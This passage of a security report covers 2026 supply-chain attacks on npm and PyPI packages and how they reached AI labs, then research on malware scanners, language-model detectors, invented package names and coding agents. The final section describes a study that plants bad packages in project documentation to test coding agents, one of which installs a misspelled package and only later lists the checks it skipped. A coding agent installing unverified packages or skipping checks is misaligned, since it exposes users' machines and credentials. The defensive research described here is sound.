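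HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* adds that the attestations were at Build Level 3 of the SLSA standard, and that researchers consider this the first documented case of malicious npm packages at that level. Build Level 3 requires that one build must not be able to poison a cache used by another, so the pipeline arguably did not meet the level that its valid signatures certified. In August, attackers from the same campaign published ten malicious versions of another npm package, a code generator for web interfaces, again with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

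The planted code ran during installation and searched for cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, password-manager files and cryptocurrency wallets. It was also a worm, which spread by itself by using any package-publishing credentials it found to publish malicious versions of those packages too. Researchers named it Mini Shai-Hulud, after an earlier npm worm. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, counted at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions by the next day, but warned that trackers disagreed and the numbers were still changing.

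The packages the worm infected included version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python library for calling the French AI company Mistral's models, along with its JavaScript counterpart and guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking the output of language models. The malicious code in the Python version of mistralai ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM, which connects its users to Mistral's models, was unaffected because it sends ordinary web requests to Mistral and never installs the mistralai package (LiteLLM, 2026). LiteLLM had chosen this design for other reasons, but it also meant having one fewer supplier to trust.

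A researcher at the security company StepSecurity spotted the malicious TanStack packages within 20 minutes. TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from outsiders. According to devtake, a technology site that summarised the post-mortem, the attacker's code happened to break TanStack's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. The npm registry does not normally let a project delete a version that other packages depend on, so some malicious files stayed available for hours after the attack became known.

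### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build pipeline, began replacing permanent passwords with temporary credentials, and started signing its Docker images. In October, an attacker still got in, using a key that had been public for part of a day in May.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of the attack. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file into a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

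On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. GitHub did not require a second login factor to use it. The attacker used the token to run short jobs in LiteLLM's build pipeline that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

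The attacker waited until 21 October to publish anything. LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and an account tied to a physical device in the office to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had started letting any two engineers release a version together, to get fixes out faster. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, which were enough to publish a release under the relaxed rule.

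The attacker still had to change the release repository. After failing to do this through the ordinary approval process, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the release job fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the two-person rule with the owner's token alone. They think the attacker preferred to use two identities because this left fewer suspicious log entries.

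LiteLLM's official pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times. The package appeared on PyPI at 11:40 UTC, and Docker images followed at 11:46. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the cloud-security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff, most of them in California, learned of it shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. there). PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

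Like the March malware, the October version used a .pth file and stole the same sorts of keys. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, it also took saved browser passwords, tokens for AI coding tools, and the model-provider keys in the LiteLLM gateway's own database. The malware installed a backdoor too. This time, users of the official Docker images were exposed as well, including those who requested the images labelled "latest" or "main-stable".

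Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The release was on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes, which press reports gave as "about two hours". Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz recognised this as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a stolen account and leave the owner with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

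Investigators have not named the October attacker. Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### The attacks compared

| Attack | Entry point | What the code sought | How long it was available | Malicious downloads | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Name that PyTorch had not registered on PyPI | SSH keys, environment variables, personal files | About 5 days | More than 2,300 (press) | PyTorch team; how is unclear |
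| XZ Utils, February–March 2024 | Contributor who became a maintainer | Control of servers through SSH | About 5 weeks | No useful count | Engineer who investigated slow logins |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Automated Trivy account, then LiteLLM's PyPI credential | Cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords | LiteLLM: at least 40 minutes, probably over an hour | LiteLLM: about 47,000 (press) | Developer whose machine crashed |
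| Axios, March 2026 | Maintainer's computer, after a fake meeting | Control of the user's computer | Just under 3 hours | No reliable count | Outside observers and users |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Unsafe checks and a poisoned build cache | Cloud keys, publishing tokens, SSH keys, wallets | Hours for some files | No reliable count | StepSecurity researcher |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Key exposed in May and never revoked | Cloud and AI-provider keys, browser passwords | PyPI: 1 h 43 min; Docker: 2 h 34 min | About 49,000 (Wiz) | Upwind researcher |

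The two LiteLLM download counts are similar but cover different lengths of time. In October, people downloaded the malicious version about 480 times a minute. At that rate, the 47,000 downloads in March would have taken 99 minutes, which again suggests that the package was available for longer than 40 minutes. The comparison is rough because more users may have pinned LiteLLM after the March attack, which would have lowered the October rate.

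The times of both the first warning and the removal are known for Axios and the October LiteLLM release. Outsiders noticed the malicious version of Axios after about 40 minutes and that of LiteLLM after 26, but removal took another 135 and 77 minutes, respectively. In both cases, roughly three-quarters of the time the malicious version was available came after someone had recognised it. Part of the delay occurred because the attacker was deleting warnings in one case and the people with the right permissions were asleep in the other.

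Even in an hour and 43 minutes, the malicious version of LiteLLM could have reached someone on a large team. A researcher who does a fresh, unpinned install of LiteLLM once every ten days would have had about a 0.7% chance of installing that version. For 100 such researchers working independently, the chance that at least one would have installed it is about 51%.

### Quiet attacks and the limits of download counts

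People discovered several of these attacks because the attackers were careless or unlucky. The March LiteLLM malware crashed machines, the TanStack code broke tests, and the XZ backdoor slowed logins enough that an engineer investigated. An attack without such side effects would be less likely to appear in a list of known attacks.

This can badly distort the public record. Suppose attackers carry out ten noisy attacks and ten quiet ones in a year, and defenders discover nine of the noisy ones but only one of the quiet ones. The record would then contain nine noisy attacks for every quiet one, even though both were equally common. Nobody knows the real ratio of noisy to quiet attacks. An attacker interested in a single lab could also write code that does nothing unless it runs on that lab's machines, so most outside researchers who examine new packages would see nothing unusual.

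The short lifetimes in the table have the same problem, because they cover only the attacks that people found. The XZ Utils attack, the most careful of the six, lasted for weeks, and it might have lasted much longer if the backdoor had run a little faster.

Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of victims. A build pipeline that reinstalls its dependencies on every run may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and the counts include downloads by mirrors and security scanners. A machine that downloads a malicious package may have no valuable credentials on it, or no internet connection. But one download can end up in a container image that runs on thousands of machines. The 49,000 downloads in October could have affected a few hundred organisations or several thousand.

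The known attackers mostly wanted credentials and money. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Rubrik that stealing credentials or other secrets was the main objective in about 52.5% of supply-chain incidents. Grafana Labs, a victim of the May worm, reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that intruders entered its GitHub environment and demanded a ransom. None of the six attackers is known to have targeted model weights.

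That is only weak evidence that nobody is trying to steal weights this way. Criminals who want money have a reason to infect as many machines as possible, and their victims soon find out when a bill or ransom demand arrives. A state that wanted a lab's weights would need to infect very few machines and would have a strong reason to hide the theft. It might not need its own malicious package, because criminals often sell the credentials they steal.

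## What happened inside AI labs that installed compromised packages

At least two AI labs ran malicious code from the 2026 attacks on their own machines: OpenAI in March and again in May, and the French lab Mistral in May. The LiteLLM attack also affected Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly, through a company that makes training data for them. Nearly all the public information about these cases comes from the companies, which have a reason to play down the damage, or from the thieves, who have a reason to exaggerate it.

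### OpenAI's signing job and Axios

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated GitHub job used to sign the company's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios on 31 March. A company that releases a Mac app signs it with a certificate that nobody else should have, then sends it to Apple for notarization, an automated malware check. By default, macOS blocks new apps that haven't been notarized. The GitHub job had access to the certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT's desktop app, the Codex coding app, Codex's command-line version and the Atlas browser.

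The job fetched a malicious version of Axios even though, as CPO Magazine points out, the malicious versions were available for only about three hours. This was more likely to happen if the job runs often. A job that starts once a day at a random time has a 12.5% chance of starting in that window, while one that starts ten times a day at random times has about a 74% chance. OpenAI has not said how often its job runs.

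OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration in the job, which referenced one of its components by a floating tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum release age for new packages. Attackers had moved tags of this kind in the Trivy attack. A commit hash keeps the component's own code from changing, but if that code downloads npm packages whenever it runs, it may still fetch a new version of them. A minimum release age of even one day would have blocked the malicious version of Axios, which was at most three hours old.

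OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. Its reasons include when the malicious code ran, when the job loaded the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. This probably means the malware ran before the job loaded the certificate. But the malicious Axios versions installed a remote-access trojan, which can stay active after the step that launched it, so the order of the steps alone doesn't rule out theft. OpenAI hasn't published the timings outsiders would need to check its conclusion.

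The company treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, switched to a new certificate, released new versions of its apps, and worked with Apple to stop anyone from notarizing software signed with the old certificate. It also reviewed past notarizations and found none it hadn't expected. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the certificate to get a fake app approved, because every notarization goes through Apple and malware on a GitHub machine can't erase Apple's records. The review doesn't show whether someone copied the certificate and kept it.

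Replacing a certificate also causes trouble for users. OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April but waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate fully, because revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. A user still complained on Apple's developer forum, in a thread titled *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, that macOS had put Codex in the bin, and an Apple support engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's post about Axios. Companies that approve Mac apps by their certificate's fingerprint also had to update their allowlists, according to an OpenAI help page.

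### Two devices without the new settings

After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up work to harden the credentials in its build pipelines, set a minimum release age in its package installers, and add software to check the provenance of new packages. It was still introducing these measures in phases when the TanStack worm appeared on 11 May, a month after the first announcement. The worm reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have blocked the download.

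The malware then got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the malware took a limited set of credentials, and says no other information or code was taken. The company isolated the affected systems, ended login sessions, replaced all credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

The repositories also held signing certificates, and OpenAI has not been clear about what happened to them. In the main text of its post, OpenAI says it is replacing certificates "as a precaution" and mentions iOS, macOS and Windows. In the questions and answers below, it adds Android and calls the signing keys for all four systems "impacted". That could mean the malware took the keys, or only that it reached the repositories where they were stored. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with any of them. Mac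 users had to update their apps again by 12 June, apparently because OpenAI was replacing the certificate it had introduced after the Axios incident.

VentureBeat quotes a security researcher who considered the replacement of the certificates a more important sign than any theft of code, because it meant the attack had reached what users rely on to recognise OpenAI's software. The worry is reasonable, but the replacement is weak evidence that anyone took the certificates, because in April OpenAI had replaced a certificate it believed was probably safe. In May, the malware did steal credentials from the repositories where the certificates were, which is a stronger reason for concern.

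The May incident also shows how hard it is to protect every machine in a large organisation. A minimum release age takes only a line or two of configuration, but somebody has to put it on every laptop and build machine, for each package installer that people use there. Suppose a company has 5,000 developer machines, and each unprotected machine has a 2% chance of installing a certain malicious release before the registry removes it. Without protection, about 100 machines would install it. If the company protects 98% of the machines, 100 remain unprotected, and the expected number of infections falls to two. But the chance of at least one infection is still

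1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

To get this below 10%, the company would have to protect all but five of its machines. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of its rollout was complete in May. Still, partial coverage reduces the number of infections much faster than it reduces the chance of having any.

It therefore matters a lot which machines get the new settings last. A laptop that can open only one unimportant repository can probably wait, while one that can reach signing certificates should be among the first. It would be even better if ordinary laptops couldn't reach those certificates at all. In the second incident, two employees' access was enough to reach repositories with certificates for four operating systems, so the attackers didn't need to get into a build pipeline. OpenAI may still have had good reasons for its order. For example, it may have started with its build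 pipelines because the Axios incident had happened there.

### Mistral's advisory and its statement to the press

The TanStack worm also reached Mistral and spread further through the company. According to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the attack involved one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the company's own packages on npm and PyPI. The npm and PyPI versions were each available for about three hours during the night of 11 to 12 May.

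The malicious script in the nine npm versions failed because it referred to a file that did not exist. The malicious code in the Python version worked, but only on Linux. This reduced the danger to people using Windows or Mac laptops, but most servers and training clusters run Linux. Mistral was both a victim and a supplier of malicious code, and the worm could have infected another lab that used Mistral's Python package.

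Mistral reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" in its advisory and closed its investigation on 14 May. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, however, Mistral told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, which the advisory does not mention. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, user data, or research and testing environments.

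Both statements may be true if Mistral doesn't count that system as part of its global infrastructure. But a customer who read only the advisory would have thought the incident was confined to one device and some bad packages.

TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, said it had taken much more. It offered 450 of Mistral's repositories for sale, about five gigabytes of code that it said Mistral used for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The price was $25,000 or less, and the group threatened to publish everything if it found no buyer within a week. TechRadar's summary presents the theft as fact, but Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that no public evidence had confirmed that the files were genuine.

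Even if they were, five gigabytes is too little to hold the weights of a large model. At two bytes per parameter, that is only 2.5 billion parameters. But it is a lot of source code. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second would delay the theft of a very large model by weeks, but it would delay the theft of five gigabytes by less than an hour and a half.

In September 2026, Mistral AI's *Security advisories* page still had no separate notice about stolen code. The page covers events that may require customers to do something, such as remove a malicious package. Customers could do nothing about a stolen training script, so the missing notice is only weak evidence that no theft took place.

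### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, hires experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

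Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nobody has confirmed that figure, although VentureBeat and others repeat it as fact. It is possible, since copying four terabytes in the nine days between the LiteLLM attack and Nolan's article would have required an average speed of about five megabytes per second. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ got the data. Researchers at Wiz thought TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$, so one group may have stolen the credentials that the other used.

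The labs were most worried about their own secrets. A custom dataset can show competitors what a lab is trying to teach its models and how it judges their answers. Nolan describes unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

The labs responded differently. Meta paused all work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two sources quoted in a WIRED report republished as *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga reports that OpenAI continued its projects while checking whether the breach had exposed its datasets, and that OpenAI said its users' data was unaffected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that Anthropic was also investigating and that Mercor faced a class action covering more than 40,000 people. Meta's pause would have kept new data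 from any intruders still in Mercor's systems, but it could not recover anything already taken.

A lab could have been affected by this breach without ever installing LiteLLM. The attack spread from the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, then to Mercor, and then to information about Mercor's customers. Pinning dependencies and setting a minimum release age on a lab's own machines would have made no difference. To reduce this risk, the lab would have to give its suppliers less information or require them to protect their software better.

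Information from the Mercor breach may also have helped outsiders use a restricted Anthropic model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. A small group in a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement by guessing the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and the group based its guess on information from the breach about Anthropic's past practices.

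If this is right, Mercor's stolen data included something useful about one of its customers. But the data was probably not enough on its own, since the group also had the contractor's access, and the group might have guessed the address without the data. The group could use the model but did not get its weights, and it reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

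### How much the labs' statements can tell us

The companies often say they have found "no evidence" of something, which means more if they were likely to detect it. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that an intruder took something important. If they could detect such a theft from their logs 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3%. If the intruder was careful and they could detect the theft only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8%. OpenAI used an outside forensics firm in both incidents, which should make its findings more reliable, but its posts don't name the firm or include its report.

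Public disclosures are also a skewed sample of incidents inside labs. OpenAI had to tell Mac users to update their apps, and Mistral had to warn people who might have installed malicious versions of its packages, so neither could have kept its incident entirely quiet. If an attacker copied a training recipe and left no customer at risk, the lab would have much less reason to announce the theft.

VentureBeat's list of four supply-chain incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 50 days is a poor measure of attacks through outside software. One of the four was a flaw security researchers found in OpenAI's Codex, and another was Anthropic's accidental publication of some of its own source code. The Axios incident isn't on the list. VentureBeat also argues that published safety evaluations of AI models do not cover the pipelines that build and release software, and recommends that customers ask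 each AI company when it last tested its pipeline and what the test covered. The answers would give outsiders some information before an attack, rather than only afterwards, as with the disclosures of 2026.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of anyone stealing a lab's model weights through a malicious package. The best-known recent copying of American models used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. US security agencies warned in September that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires access to a model but not to its weights, so it may be an easier way to get some of the same abilities, though anyone who wants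 an exact copy would still need the weights.

Anthropic seems to take the risk seriously even without a known case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't verify that, but six weeks is a long delay in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would probably not have accepted it if it had thought its existing protection was good enough for the next model.

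## Experiments on whether scanners and AI agents can recognise a malicious package

In most recorded attacks, the malicious release was already being installed when someone noticed it. Automatically scanning every new release might stop an attack earlier. Researchers have tested conventional scanners, which look for features of known malware, and language models that read the code. They have also tested AI coding agents, which now choose and install packages themselves, often before anyone has looked at the package's name.

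### Scanners that count suspicious features

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on a public collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. Without running a package, the detectors count features of its files, such as calls to 215 functions that malware often uses, text that looks encoded, and suspicious sequences like reading a file and then contacting the network. The best detector used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees into one score for each package.

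The operator of such a detector has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless packages. Montaruli and colleagues first set the threshold so that 1% of harmless packages caused a false alarm. At that setting, XGBoost caught 95% of the malicious packages, while GuardDog, an open-source scanner with hand-written rules, caught 7%.

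The researchers then disguised the malicious packages without changing what they did. An automatic search combined changes such as encoding web addresses, adding useless code and writing function calls in unusual ways, and kept the combinations that lowered the detector's score. XGBoost caught only 24% of the disguised packages. After the researchers added disguised packages to its training data, it caught 87% of a freshly disguised set. That set used the same types of disguise as the training data, so an attacker with a new type might evade the detector much more often.

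Real malware was harder to catch than the test collection, even though most of it used none of these disguises. Of 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI in late 2024, 354 were malicious. The ordinary XGBoost detector caught 242 of them (68%), and the version with the extra training caught 246. The training made little difference because only about a quarter of the malicious packages they found were disguised in these ways. More attackers would probably disguise their packages if scanners stopped more of them.

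Even 68% may be too high. The researchers took their list of malicious releases from public databases and their own checks of flagged packages, so malware that nobody has found counted as harmless.

### Language models that read the code

In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They collected 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless packages but, to save money, ran the detection test on one file each from only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. Each model judged these files with five prompt styles and two or three settings for how random its answers were.

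The models rarely missed malware, but they often flagged harmless files. Only 1.6% of configurations caught fewer than half of the malicious files, while in 51% of configurations most alarms were false. GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes with any prompt, while several smaller models did well with one prompt and badly with another. Qwen-3 Coder went from the worst possible score to a perfect one when the researchers changed only the randomness setting. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which often helps language models, made most of them flag nearly every file.

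A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would have about a 39% chance of flagging none of the 93 in the test, and a model that catches only 80% of malware would have about an 11% chance of catching all ten malicious files.

The files were also short. The harmless packages had at most 260 lines of code, and half of the malicious ones had 36 or fewer. An attacker who hijacks a large project can hide a few lines among many thousands.

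Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to name the malicious behaviours in all 370 malicious packages, from a list of 47. About 74% of the answers named some behaviours correctly, missed others and listed some that the package didn't contain. The models often labelled an ordinary download or a standard installation script as an attack, which suggests that they matched familiar-looking code without analysing what it did. The researchers recommend using language models as a first filter and having a person confirm each alarm.

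*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested disguised code separately, by putting about 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless packages through a program that scrambles code. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 97% on ordinary packages to 69% on the scrambled ones. It still caught 99% of the scrambled malware, but it also wrongly flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages as malicious.

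The two disguise experiments therefore produced opposite errors. Montaruli and colleagues disguised only the malware and searched for changes that made it look harmless, while Guo and colleagues scrambled both malicious and harmless code, which made the harmless code look suspicious. Most developers of open-source Python packages don't scramble their code, so GPT-4.1 would wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless packages on PyPI than it did in Guo and colleagues' experiment. An attacker who adapts a disguise to GPT-4.1 might also get more malware past it than a general scrambling program did.

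Guo and colleagues improved the results with PyGuard, a system that gives the model a library of 304 behaviour patterns. They built the library partly from harmless code that older scanners had wrongly flagged, which helps the model distinguish malicious code from harmless code that looks similar. PyGuard was 98% accurate on the scrambled packages and raised only two false alarms on nearly 2,400 harmless packages in the main test. Over three months on PyPI, it flagged 233 new packages, of which 219 were malicious and not yet in the public databases the researchers checked.

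PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages in the main test. Eight imported a malicious dependency, six fetched code from elsewhere when they ran, and five kept the malicious code in files that weren't Python. The attacker who hijacked Axios also put the malicious code in a dependency.

### Why most alarms can be false

Malicious releases are rare, so even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 releases include 10 malicious ones, and a scanner catches 99% of malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 10 malicious releases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

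In general, if a fraction b of releases is malicious, and the scanner catches a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

db / (db + f(1 − b)).

In the example, just under 1% of alarms are real. Catching every malicious release would barely change that share, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain. Lowering f from 1% to 0.01% would leave about ten false alarms, so about half of the alarms would be real.

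A person who spends ten minutes on each of the 1,010 alarms would need 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to find ten malicious releases. After dismissing a hundred false alarms in a row, that person may also dismiss a real one. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real alarms, they and the scanner together catch 79% of malicious releases instead of 99%.

Requiring a second scanner to agree before a release is flagged could greatly reduce false alarms. If the second scanner were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, the pair would wrongly flag about ten harmless releases and still catch 98% of the malicious ones. But scanners tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging harmless programs that download files or run commands, so the real improvement would be smaller.

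Malicious releases are more common on PyPI than in this example. Montaruli and colleagues tested their final detector on 91,949 releases from 37 days in spring 2025, and 216 of them, about one in 425, were known to be malicious.

| False-alarm setting | Malicious releases caught (of 216) | False alarms | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% |
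| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2% |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.8% |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work, according to interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite. At one minute per alarm, checking the alarms from the 1% setting would take about three hours a week. The 0.1% setting would reduce that to about half an hour, but it misses more than half of the malicious releases. PyPI piloted its own malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

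A lab has an easier task than PyPI because it only needs to check the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues tested the detector on 584 Python dependencies that a large software company used in some of its products. Those dependencies had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, or just over one a day. At the same rate, a lab with 5,000 dependencies might expect about ten a day, which a small security team could handle.

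None of the company's dependencies had a malicious release during that time, so the trial measured the burden of using the scanner but not how much malware it would catch. The 91% detection rate at this setting comes from PyPI as a whole, where much of the malware is in new packages that nobody depends on.

### Old malware and near-copies in the tests

Attackers often publish the same malicious code under many names, which can make a test too easy. Guo and colleagues found 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code in 8,543 malicious packages. Montaruli and colleagues grouped the 92 malicious packages they caught at the 0.1% setting into 22 campaigns. If researchers split such packages at random into training and test sets, near-copies of the same attack can land in both, and a detector can then score well by recognising attacks it has already seen.

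Detection rates fell on newer malware. XGBoost's rate dropped from 95% on the older collection to 68% on PyPI's live releases. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GuardDog fell from 94% to 68% on more recent packages, and GPT-4.1 without the pattern library fell from 98% to 79%. New attacks may be harder to recognise, but near-copies in the older tests probably explain part of the difference.

Language models have a further advantage on old malware because their training data may include the packages or articles about them. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Guo and colleagues tried to avoid it by using packages collected up to July 2024, a month after GPT-4.1's training data ends, but a package collected in July may have been public for much longer.

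Test conditions can matter more than the choice of scanner. Guo and colleagues ran GuardDog with its normal rules, and it caught 94% of the malware but wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless packages. When Montaruli and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate to 1%, GuardDog caught 7% of the malware. A lab that compares products by their advertised detection rates should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

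The best current models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and would probably do better on all of these tests. But to make human review easy across a whole registry, they would need to raise extremely few false alarms, and a test with 93 harmless files is far too small to measure such a low rate.

### Package names that AI models invent

When language models write code, they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation, which is called slopsquatting. The first large study, by Spracklen and colleagues, examined 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references, and the open models invented 21.7%. Of the 205,474 different names the models invented, 81% came from one model each.

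*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same programming questions and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package references in their 199,840 answers. Commercial models had hardly improved since 2024. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented packages about as often as the commercial ones.

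Churilov first reported higher rates, of 4.6% to 6.1%. Some correct import statements had been counted as mistakes, because a Python package can have one name on PyPI and another in code. In November Churilov checked the names against the live registries and removed these cases, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The old questions may also have been in the new models' training data, which would make the models look better than they are.

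All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. The registries already block some of the names, and no outsider can register the four that are in an organisation's reserved section of npm.

Churilov's list of these names was accidentally public for about six months, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. In that time, one of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of 2,178 unpublished names. Both rates are about 1%, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. At least one of the 25 registered packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to protect people.

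On these figures, the danger from any single recommendation appears small. If 4% of package references are invented and someone registers 1% of those names, about one reference in 2,500 leads to a package registered this way, and many of these packages may be harmless. But attackers would choose the names that models invent most often, which would raise the risk. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

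A wrong package name that already exists can be worse than an invented one, because the installation succeeds and the agent may never notice the mistake. If the package doesn't exist, the agent gets an error and can look for the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes tests of coding models that run on a user's own computer. An automatic check flagged 179 of 823 package names (22%) as invented, but half of those were on PyPI. One was "skimage", although the package people want is scikit-image.

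### Coding agents that install packages

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether coding agents notice when a project's own instructions lead them to a bad package. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools and decides which commands need a person's permission. The researchers tested nine combinations of seven models and four widely used harnesses: Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Copilot CLI.

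Each agent had to set up a small Python project, install its dependencies and check that it worked. The prompt did not mention security. The researchers had changed only the project's documentation or configuration, for example to misspell a package's name, request a version with a known vulnerability, or point to an untrusted registry. They repeated most of the 12 scenarios ten times with each agent, and counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything.

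The agents corrected obvious misspellings in nearly every run. They did less well with plausible alternatives, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core". They almost always missed untrusted registries and vulnerable versions. Agents seem to recognise many package names but rarely check where a package comes from. An attacker who controls the registry can therefore supply malicious code under the correct name.

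The harness mattered as much as the model. With an untrusted registry on the same computer, one model caught the attack in all 10 runs in one harness but in only 9 of 30 in another. When the untrusted registry was on the internet, the model caught the attack in none of 10 runs in the first harness and all 10 in the second. A lab therefore can't assume a model that behaves safely in one product will do so in another.

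Asking agents to be careful helped only with the danger the prompt named. In one comparison, a prompt about vulnerable versions raised the number of attacks caught from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10, but it didn't make agents check registries. The agents often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. One installed a misspelled package and, when the researchers asked afterwards, described in detail the checks it had skipped.

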